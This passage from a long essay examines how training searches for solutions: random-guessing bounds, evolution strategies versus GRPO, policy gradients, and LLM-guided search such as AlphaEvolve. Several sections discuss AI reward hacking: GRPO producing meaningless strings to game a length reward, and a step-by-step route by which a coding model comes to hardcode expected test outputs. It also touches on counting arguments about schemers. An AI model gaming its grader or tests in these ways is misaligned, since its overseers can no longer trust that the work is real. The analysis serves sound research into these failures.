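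Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved something similar for deep networks whose weights can take any value within a range. They imagine a learner that picks at random from all the parameter settings that fit the data. Nobody could run it in practice, but it has no preference for simple solutions, so any success must come from the network and the data. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, could explain the data, and the learner uses a larger one that is W wide and D deep. With n training examples, the chance of a wrong answer on a new input is then at most about

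wdWD / n

if we leave out constants and logarithms. For a small network 10 wide and 3 deep inside a larger one 100 wide and 10 deep, the top of the fraction is 30,000, so the guarantee means nothing until there are considerably more examples than that. A weaker guarantee holds even if someone has corrupted some of the labels.

The theorem applies only where a small network can explain the data. "Simple" here means easy for this kind of network to compute, and the simplest solution needn't be the one the designers wanted. For example, flipping a Lego block over is simpler than stacking it.

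Counting settings makes the general method defensible, but it doesn't tell us how many settings produce schemers. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that "pursue some goal or other" is a short specification, which would favour schemers. The same commenter accepted that deception takes extra computation, because a schemer has to track both the truth and its cover story, which would count against them. Nobody has measured either effect in a large model. Carlsmith's strict argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion, but an estimate of 0.1 percent also looks much too confident for a quantity that nobody knows how to count.

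### Experiments with random guessing

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient descent and random guessing choose the same solutions. They trained a million small networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each network started from different random parameters, learned from the same 10,000 images, and stopped training once it labelled them all correctly. The researchers then recorded how each network labelled the same 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, and more than half of them get between 47 and 53 images wrong.

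Guessing parameters until a network got all 10,000 training images right would have taken far too long, so the researchers estimated what such guessing would find. They used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact when a network's layers are infinitely wide.

The two methods agreed closely. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88 percent of the new images on average, and the simulated guesses mislabelled 1.61 percent. Both methods produced the same 913 labellings, which covered 97.7 percent of the trained networks and 99.96 percent of the simulated guesses. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90 percent of the results from either method. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for pictures of clothes, film reviews and measurements of the upper atmosphere, and with several variants of gradient descent.

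Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did use real guesses in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. One of their methods draws random parameters until a network gets every training example right. They found that, with small training sets, networks chosen this way did about as well on new data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The training sets had to be small because the number of guesses needed grows so fast with the number of examples. If each guess had an even chance of getting each label right, fitting ten yes-or-no examples would take about a thousand guesses, and fitting a hundred would take about 10³⁰. Simplicity bias improves those odds, but not nearly enough to train a language model from scratch by guessing.

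Many researchers think that gradient methods have a helpful bias of their own. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys this work. Theorists have proved that in particular settings gradient descent favours, for example, solutions with small parameters or ones that separate two classes by a wide margin. This is compatible with the results of Mingard and colleagues, who also found small differences between optimisers and between batch sizes. They claim that the network mostly determines which solution is found and the optimiser makes adjustments. But they mention another study that compared the two approaches without assuming infinitely wide layers and found larger differences, so the close agreement may partly reflect their approximation.

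The tests were also narrow. Two networks that label the same 100 digits identically could still classify a letter of the alphabet or a badly smudged digit differently. The experiments are good evidence that random guessing and gradient descent generalise alike to new inputs of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, where unintended behaviour is most worrying.

### Evolution strategies for language models

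Since 2025, researchers have been able to make a similar comparison on language models with billions of parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) took models that were already trained and improved them without gradients. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added different random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

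Their main task was Countdown, a number puzzle in which a model might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with standard reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models. On one model, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10 percent to 60.5 percent, while GRPO reached 32.5 percent.

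*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two of the same models and got the opposite ranking. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) then found a small advantage for evolution strategies on a newer model. On Countdown, the lead was 0.6 percentage points after 100 rounds and 4.1 after 300 (the result in the table).

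| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | Hoy and colleagues | 78.6% | 74.5% |

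GRPO's accuracy on the same Qwen model was almost four times as high in one experiment as in the other. The implementation and settings evidently matter more here than whether the method uses a gradient. Abdi and colleagues say the two methods came within three or four percentage points of each other. That is true of most of their results, but the gap was 22 points for Llama on Countdown.

Qiu and colleagues also reported that evolution strategies were less prone to reward hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers, and scored each answer only by how close its length was to that of the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned full marks. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did in four runs at each of two settings,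 and one of those settings reached an average score as high as any of GRPO's.

They suggest two reasons. GRPO makes a random choice at every word, which gives it many chances to find a trick. Evolution strategies average the scores of many slightly altered models, so a trick that works only with very precise parameters scores poorly. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is one model on one task. The model trained with GRPO also stopped producing symbols when the researchers increased a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers. Evolution strategies can still exploit a loophole that is easy to find. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that one had discovered a bug in the video game Q*bert that gave it an enormous score.

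### Equal scores and different side effects

Hoy and colleagues compared how the two methods changed the model's parameters as well as its scores. After training on Countdown, evolution strategies had moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO had, in a direction almost perpendicular to GRPO's. Yet blends of the two trained models' parameters, in various proportions, performed about as well as the originals. The two solutions therefore seem to lie in one broad region of high accuracy.

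Most of the extra movement was a random walk. Most directions in parameter space hardly affect the task, so the scores don't push the model either way along them and the noise builds up. According to Hoy and colleagues, the total distance should then be about

α × √(dT / N)

where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies in each round. Their experiment used a learning rate of 0.00075, about 4 billion parameters, 100 rounds and 30 copies, which gives a distance of about 87. They measured 87.28. After three more tasks of 100 rounds each, the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.00. Almost all of the change that evolution strategies made to this model therefore had nothing to do with the tasks.

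Changes that are irrelevant to one task can matter for another. Over the four tasks, evolution strategies lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while GRPO left it slightly higher, at 78.3. But on an instruction-following test, evolution strategies gained about two points and GRPO lost about one. Abdi and colleagues saw a clearer loss. Their model had almost stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 rounds, but its score on an older test of common sense kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best.

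So the search method changed which solution the model reached, and a developer who looked only at the training score would have missed the difference. This seems to me the most useful result in the comparison.

### How far the results carry over to large models

Nobody can check whether random guessing from scratch would produce the same language model as pretraining, because the guessing would never finish. The best available evidence concerns what happens after pretraining. Gan and Isola, whose random changes to pretrained models rivalled standard training, also found that among Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, random changes improved larger models more often. On some tasks, most of the changes helped. The helpful changes were usually specialised, so one that made a model better at arithmetic might make it worse at chemistry.

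A small experiment of theirs suggests that pretraining data largely determines which nearby solutions a blind search can find. They trained a simple network to continue curves, then tested 1,000 randomly altered copies on continuing a straight line. When the network had trained on many kinds of curve, the copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct. When it had trained only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect and the changes didn't improve it. When it had no training, none of the altered copies came close.

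Gan and Isola conclude that once a model is pretrained well enough, it doesn't much matter which method improves it. That fits the Countdown results, but it probably holds only for skills the model is already close to having. The gains from their method levelled off as they made more guesses, and they suggest that very different skills may require a longer and more structured search.

Changing the training data can also change whether a program learns the intended solution, even when the search method stays the same. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, cited in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a program was trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed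 the problem. A developer could have predicted the risk without knowing anything about gradients, by noticing that "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward.

Both sides of the evolution dispute therefore put too much weight on how blind the search is. Those who cite evolution as a warning don't need training to be blind, because a perfectly guided search can also find a rule that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. Their critics are right that training is more direct than natural selection, but that is reassuring only about behaviour the data and loss cover. To forecast what a model will do, it is usually more informative to ask which other rules would have earned the same score and which of them the network could learn most easily.

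Reinforcement learning complicates this advice because the search helps create its own data. Mingard and colleagues gave every network the same 10,000 images, so the search method could affect only how a network fitted them, whereas the CoastRunners program learned from the places its boat had visited.

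## Reinforcement learning: which strategies get tried and which get strengthened

The CoastRunners program could learn to circle in the lagoon only after its boat had reached it. The same limit applies when reinforcement learning is used to train a language model, because training uses only the scores of answers the model has written.

### The policy-gradient update

Suppose a model gives each possible answer y to a question with probability p(y), and the grader would give that answer a reward R(y). The expected reward is the average of the rewards, weighted by how likely each answer is:

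J = Σ p(y) R(y)

The symbol Σ means a sum over every possible answer. Developers want to raise J by changing the model's parameters, which changes the probabilities but not the rewards. If ∇ stands for the gradient, this gives

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y)

This sum is no use in practice, because it includes every answer the model could conceivably write, and nobody could score them all. A rule from calculus solves the problem. The gradient of the logarithm of p is the gradient of p divided by p, so we can replace ∇p(y) with p(y) ∇log p(y):

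∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

Each term is now weighted by p(y), so the sum is an average over the model's own answers. Developers can estimate it by sampling a few answers, multiplying each answer's reward by the gradient of its log probability, and averaging the results. Methods based on this formula are called policy-gradient methods.

Backpropagation can find the gradient of the log probability because the log probability depends only on the model. The reward is just a number that multiplies this gradient, so training doesn't require information about how the grader works.

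Suppose a model chooses between strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. It has one adjustable number for each strategy, and a higher number makes that strategy more likely. The softmax function, which language models also use, converts these numbers into probabilities. If the model tries B and earns a reward of 1, the update raises B's number in proportion to 0.7 and lowers A's and C's in proportion to 0.6 and 0.1. The update is the same even if C would have earned a reward of 100, because C's reward has no effect until the model tries C.

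An untried strategy can still become more likely indirectly. Most methods subtract the average score of a group of answers from each answer's score. Answers below the average then become less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. Strategies also share parameters, so a model rewarded for checking its arithmetic might start checking its spelling too. But neither effect depends on how well the untried strategy would score.

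### How rare a strategy can be and still be found

If a strategy has a chance s of appearing in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A strategy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts. A strategy with a 1 in a billion chance per attempt has only a 0.1 percent chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts.

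Once a strategy has appeared, it can spread quickly. In a simple model, each update multiplies the strategy's odds by e^(reward gap), where the gap is how much more reward the strategy gets than the alternatives. A gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65 with each update. The same rule described the mechanic's explanations and the moths, except that here e^reward is the "fit". Biologists call it replicator dynamics.

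| Chance per attempt | Attempts needed for a 63% chance of seeing it | Updates needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 19 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 42 |

Rarity mostly makes a strategy harder to discover. The strategy in the last row is 100,000 times harder to find than the one above it, but takes only about twice as many updates to strengthen.

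The last column is optimistic because it assumes infinitely large batches, so that every update reflects the strategy's true share and reward. A real batch of 1,000 answers would contain a 1-in-10,000 strategy less than a tenth of the time, so most of the early updates would not strengthen it. GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the scores. If only one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, it is reinforced 3.9 times as strongly as each success would be if half the group had succeeded.

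### When the grader is hidden

To test whether this search is directed, imagine giving two copies of a base model the same programming problem and the same random numbers. A hidden grader rewards one copy for code that passes a set of tests, and another rewards the second copy for short code. The first batch of answers will be identical for both copies, because neither has received any information about its grader. By the two-chefs test, the first batch is not coupled to the grader.

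After the first update the copies start to differ, but only because of selection. If the developers secretly swapped the graders just before the hundredth batch, the swap would not change that batch. The model would be like the chef who moved to the hospital and kept thinking of salty dishes. In Kronfeldner's terms, the influence of its earlier rewards is a constraint left by past selection.

The first batch is still far from random, because it depends on the request in the prompt, though not on the hidden grader. If the prompt asks for a program that reverses a list instead of one that sorts it, the model will write different code, usually closer to what the new prompt asks for.

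When reinforcement learning begins, a language model can already infer fairly well what people are asking for, but it has no information about the peculiarities of its grader. The updates then make it more likely to do whatever the grader rewards, even where that conflicts with the request. Ordinary gradient descent starts from nearly the opposite position, since it responds to the loss from the first step and is unaffected by any intention that the loss leaves out.

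The three camps could agree on what the model did in the first batch but would describe it differently. Campbell would call the answers blind in his later sense, because the model doesn't know which of them will pass. Kronfeldner could call them guided with respect to the request but undirected with respect to the grader's peculiarities. Dietrich places language models at the fully sighted end of his scale, but by his definition a search with a hidden standard belongs at the other end.

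### Whether training adds abilities or makes old ones more likely

Because a model rarely samples unlikely strategies, reinforcement learning should mostly strengthen things the base model already does occasionally. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether it does anything more. Most of their experiments use automatic checks of mathematics or code to assign rewards, a setup called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

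Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but reduced the share of those problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts.

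A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by luck. The check is small, but it makes guessing an unlikely explanation for the whole result.

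They also found that training a model on a stronger model's answers raised its success rate no matter how many attempts it was given. That fits the sampling account, because the new candidates came from outside the model being trained.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2025 with a method called ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with measures to keep its answers varied, and argued that it could then solve problems its base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Four of them later worked on *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which tests ProRL's models more closely. It compares models question by question and allows up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks.

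The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Some of these changes are probably luck, because a model that solves a question about once in 10,000 attempts could easily solve it in one run and not in the next. But luck alone should have produced roughly as many gains as losses.

| Task, first version of ProRL | Attempts | Base model | ProRL |
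|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg-counting puzzles | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Leg-counting puzzles | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. ProRL had trained on these tasks, and part of its original advantage may have come from learning how to present answers. Wu and colleagues noticed that the base model often wrote its answers in a form the checker didn't expect, so they clarified the instructions and made the checking more flexible before comparing the two models.

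They also point out that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability above zero. A "new" ability therefore has to mean one that was previously too rare to find in a realistic number of attempts, so part of the dispute depends on how many attempts count as realistic.

### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found surprising evidence in *Spurious Rewards* that training can draw out existing habits. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics, with a grader that ignored the answers and gave each one a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4 to 70.8 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong ones raised it by 24.1.

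Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were considerably more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90 percent, and much of the improvement in accuracy came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

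The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but Shao and colleagues found a gain from training on them. They attribute it to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a word's probability. They show that clipping biases the model towards what it already tends to write. When they removed clipping, the model no longer improved consistently, and some runs got better or worse by chance.

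Other researchers emphasise different mechanisms. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces such gains to answers the model had memorised. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. In all of these accounts, the grader contributed no information about mathematics, so whatever helped must already have been in the model.

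Rewards still matter. The same spurious rewards usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit. Correct rewards worked best even for the Qwen model. With correct rewards, its use of code rose at first, then gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

### Joining old skills into new ones

The best evidence on the other side comes from tasks that researchers invented so they could control what a model had learned beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 operations on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name. One operation removes repeated letters, so "balloon" becomes "balon", and another repeats the whole string. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, and tested the model on combinations of operations that the reinforcement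 learning hadn't included.

Accuracy on combinations of three operations rose from about 5 to 30 percent, and on combinations of four from 1 to 15 percent. Reinforcement learning on single operations produced almost no such improvement. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. We would expect the lead to grow if the model had learned something that the starting model couldn't easily produce with more attempts.

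Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier experiments missed this because they used problems that base models could already solve. Yuan's group saw the older pattern on their own easy problems, where the lead shrank with more attempts. This is a good explanation, though the evidence for it comes from a very artificial task.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) traced how such a combination forms. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right single letter. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The model had only 256 tokens for each answer, so the step-by-step solutions to harder problems didn't fit.

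The base model failed on all 32 of the hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning made problems of this difficulty solvable within 16 attempts. It first strengthened the ordinary steps. Much later, the model began to combine steps, for example by jumping straight from "bae" to "a". These combined steps had never appeared as single steps in pretraining. They overtook the ordinary ones after about 12,500 rounds of training, and the model reused many of them across problems.

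The base model's pretraining still mattered. When it contained few long chains of simplifying steps, the combined steps never became established. Showing the model more simplifying steps without arranging them in chains didn't help.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model. They first taught it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long for this method, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits from the respective sets in 16 attempts. It also correctly used a type of shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and training had never required.

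### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

The question was still under debate in November 2026, according to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). The paper reports that reinforcement learning often changes a model so little that a linear approximation around the base model describes the result well. Longer training can take the model further, mainly on unfamiliar tasks where the base model struggles. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), from the same month, reaches a more sceptical conclusion, finding that training changed which answers a model gave in arithmetic without reshaping how the model internally represented its reasoning errors.

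*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) weakens the sceptics' main argument. A falling pass@256 can hide new successes, because too much training on problems the model already solves makes it lose other solutions. Some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt became solvable during training. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's. This may be partly because lowering the probability of failed answers leaves more for untried ones.

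*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, suggests that the conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already suited the task. I find this explanation the most convincing. On familiar problems, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and can lose some rare ones. When the task rewards combining skills the model already has, reinforcement learning can build solutions that the base model would almost never produce in full. *Composition-RL* (2026) offers some support for this outside toy tasks. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of ordinary problems joined together reached 78 percent accuracy on chains of three, compared with 58 percent when trained on the same problems separately.

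These experiments mostly used models of at most 32 billion parameters and far less computation than the leading companies have available. With more computation, a training run can make more attempts and find rarer strategies, so the limits that Yue and colleagues measured may not apply to the largest training runs.

### How unintended strategies get in

An unintended strategy, like an intended one, gets strengthened only if the model tries it and it scores better than the alternatives. The strategies most likely to take over quickly are therefore those the base model already uses sometimes. When Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99 percent of its answers within 20 updates. When they trained models with their other rewards, the ones that had never written code before training still wrote none afterwards.

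Selection by score also can't tell a valid shortcut from a trick. In the experiment with letters, the grader checked only the format of the answer and the final letter, so a model could have broken the rules along the way and still earned the reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that GRPO nevertheless kept false steps rare. For a given habit, such as a particular false step, its push is proportional to

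share of successes with the habit − share of failures with the habit

Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed, and a false step appears in 1 of the successes and 6 of the 12 failures. The push is 25 − 50 = −25 percentage points, so the false step becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains the model to imitate only the successful answers, would teach it the false step from that one success. In the experiment, models trained this way accumulated many more false steps.

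This is reassuring only because the false steps usually led to failure. GRPO was good at finding what scored well, which in this task was mostly following the rules. If a false step had reliably produced the right final letter, the same formula would have strengthened it.

A strategy that the base model would almost never produce can also arise from parts that it produces fairly often. Suppose a trick has three parts, and each part appears independently in 1 attempt in 1,000. The whole trick appears in 1 attempt in a billion, so if only the complete trick raises the score, a million attempts will almost certainly miss it. But if each part adds 0.5 to the score by itself, a million attempts will contain each part about a thousand times. Under the replicator rule, each part appears in about half of attempts after 14 updates, and by then about one attempt in seven contains all three.

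A programming model might go through something similar. It could first learn to read the tests before writing code, which legitimately improves its score. It might then start checking its program against the particular examples in the tests. When it can't solve one, it might write that example's expected output directly into the program, and eventually do this for every test. Each change is small and raises the score. A developer who sampled the base model might often see it read the tests first but never see it hardcode the output for every test.

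The choice of training problems affects which of these routes exist. In the letter experiment, 60 percent of the training problems were easy enough to solve by ordinary steps, so the model could earn rewards for those steps before it had learned to combine them. Developers can also change what a model tries without changing the grader. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has another model write the opening steps of a solution, so the model in training continues from points it would rarely reach alone. This should help it find good solutions it would have missed, but the method doesn't prevent it from finding loopholes too.

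*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model could solve its training tasks in the intended way and then fall back on a more brittle strategy in an unfamiliar domain. So checking how a model solves its training problems is useful, but it can't guarantee that the model will approach different problems the same way.

Some strategies need early steps that earn no reward themselves. Rewards for partial success can't lead a model to these strategies, so the model has to produce the whole strategy in a single attempt. This is extremely unlikely if it chooses each step independently, but much more likely if it can work out during the attempt what the later steps will need.

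## Search by language models while they work on a task

Planning makes the three-part trick much more likely. Suppose the first part still appears in 1 attempt in 1,000, but a model that has written it can identify what is missing, so it has a 50% chance of adding each of the other two parts. The whole trick then appears in about 1 attempt in 4,000 instead of 1 in a billion.

A language model can plan like this because it writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything it has written so far and any error messages it has received. Suppose a model writes a program to count the days between two dates, runs it, and gets an error message showing that the answer should have been 366, not 365. Its next version will probably account for leap years, although its parameters haven't changed. A model that started again without seeing the message might keep making the same mistake.

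### How AlphaEvolve works

Some systems run this cycle automatically and keep a record of every attempt. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model suggests edits. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the new program, and adds it to the database with its score.

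On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They usually had the language model write programs that searched for a solution, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One suggestion from the model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates. The model's suggestions drew on the mathematics it had learned, but the programs it wrote could still try candidates more or less at random.

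AlphaEvolve's variation also differs from mutation because past scores can change the direction of the next step as well as its starting point. In Nanay's example of the growing animals, selection raises the starting point, but the next generation still varies by two feet in either direction. AlphaEvolve's model receives the scores of earlier programs, so if the more symmetrical arrangements have scored better, it can generate one that is even more symmetrical.

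Even a hint about what score is possible can help. One of the problems was to find small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a q-by-q grid, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5, and eventually reached the full amount. For q = 10,201, q log q is roughly 100,000 and q^1.5 is about a million.

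But more knowledge didn't always help. Experiments that used only the most capable models sometimes did worse than ones that also occasionally used a cheaper model. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were generally worse but added variety.

### What happens when the model knows less about the task

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models have more creative ideas when they know less about the problem. They took the name and approach from Campbell's theory and measured creativity with Simonton's formula, c = (1 − p)u(1 − v).

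Xu and colleagues used five models from the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families and 12 tasks from biology, spacecraft navigation, machine learning and neuroscience. Each proposal had two stages. In the first, the model read a description of the task, looked for a real paper in an assigned field, and chose one mechanism to borrow from it. In the second, it read the full task and wrote a program that used the mechanism. The researchers withheld information only in the first stage.

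They measured the information in a shorter task description, in bits, by how much better three small language models predicted the full description when they were given the shorter one. Ten bits means the full description became about a thousand times more probable. For one genetics task, an 11-bit description mentioned only features that vary across a lattice. A 22-bit description identified the features as genes in a slice of tissue.

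Each model made 112 proposals for each task at each level of information. Xu and colleagues estimated the three parts of the formula in different ways:

- **p, the probability of the idea.** Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the proposals into groups that expressed the same idea, and p was the group's share of the total. Since 1 − p would nearly always be close to 1, they replaced it with 1 − log(group size) / log(number of proposals). An idea that appeared once out of 112 scored 1, and an idea that appeared ten times scored 0.51.
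- **u, the usefulness of the idea.** They ran the program and placed its score between a baseline, which counted as 0, and the best result in any of their experiments, which counted as 1. If the baseline was 0.85 and the best result 0.92, a program that scored 0.90 had a u of 0.71.
- **v, the prior evidence that the idea would work.** A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task, the borrowed paper and the proposal, and gave a number from 0 to 1.

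An idea that appeared ten times, with a u of 0.71 and a v of 0.3, would therefore have a creativity of 0.51 × 0.71 × 0.7, or about 0.25.

The table compares their method, with and without the full description, to three other ways of prompting. "Top" means the average for the best 1 percent of proposals, or roughly the best proposal in each 112. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much a result might vary by chance.

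| Method | Top creativity | Top usefulness | Mean originality | Mean non-obviousness (1 − v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned field, limited information | 0.530 ± 0.043 | 0.571 ± 0.041 | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 0.713 ± 0.012 |
| Assigned field, full description | 0.462 ± 0.045 | 0.524 ± 0.043 | 0.926 ± 0.004 | 0.609 ± 0.015 |
| Search by analogy | 0.429 ± 0.049 | 0.508 ± 0.050 | 0.914 ± 0.007 | 0.492 ± 0.037 |
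| Search across fields | 0.369 ± 0.052 | 0.531 ± 0.045 | 0.871 ± 0.012 | 0.263 ± 0.020 |
| Free choice of paper | 0.117 ± 0.025 | 0.530 ± 0.050 | 0.598 ± 0.020 | 0.104 ± 0.015 |

Withholding information clearly made the ideas more varied and less obvious. The evidence that it made the best ideas more creative is weaker. Top creativity rose by 0.068, only slightly more than the uncertainty in the difference if we treat the two results as independent. Both methods used the same models and tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more conclusive.

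The prompt also made more difference than the missing information. With the full description, assigning the model a field instead of letting it choose any paper raised top creativity from 0.117 to 0.462. Top usefulness hardly changed, so most of the gain in creativity came from ideas that were rarer and less obvious, which are two of the three things the formula rewards. These ideas still worked about as well as the familiar ones, which doesn't follow from the definition.

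Xu and colleagues had five researchers with PhD-level expertise check the two judgements that models had made. For 150 pairs of proposals, the researchers agreed with the model on 84 percent of the pairs it had grouped together, but on only 73 percent of those it had separated. The model evidently counted some repeated ideas as different, which would make originality look too high. The researchers also rated how obvious 150 successful proposals were, without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.56. On a scale from 1 to 5 for non-obviousness, they gave the new method's proposals an average of 3.64 and those from search by analogy 2.97.

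This is decent support for the scores, but only one expert rated each proposal, so nobody knows how well the experts would have agreed. The experts compared the new method with search by analogy. They didn't compare proposals made with limited and full information, and the claim about withholding information needs that comparison to support it.

A deeper problem is that v in Simonton's theory is the searcher's own foreknowledge, but here a different model estimated it after reading a full description that the proposer hadn't seen. Its estimate measures how predictable the idea's success would have been to a well-informed onlooker, which is closer to the Patent Office's test of obviousness. The judging model could also rate an idea as surprising only because its language is unfamiliar. One of the best programs detected anomalies with a mechanism from the physics of superconductors, and a plain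 description of the same calculation might have seemed less surprising.

Xu and colleagues also did not check whether v predicts success. If v is a good estimate of foreknowledge, ideas with a v of 0.8 should work considerably more often than ideas with a v of 0.2. The researchers could have tested this, because they had more than 46,000 proposals with known results.

They used those results to train a model to predict which proposals were worth running. When the model discarded half of the proposals, it kept 82 percent of the most useful 5 percent. Models without this training did worse, even when they saw four similar proposals and their results. This suggests that models without such training are fairly poor at predicting what will work on these tasks, which is another reason to be careful with v. The trained model had learned from 40,733 earlier proposals on the same tasks, so it saves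 time only after a lot of testing.

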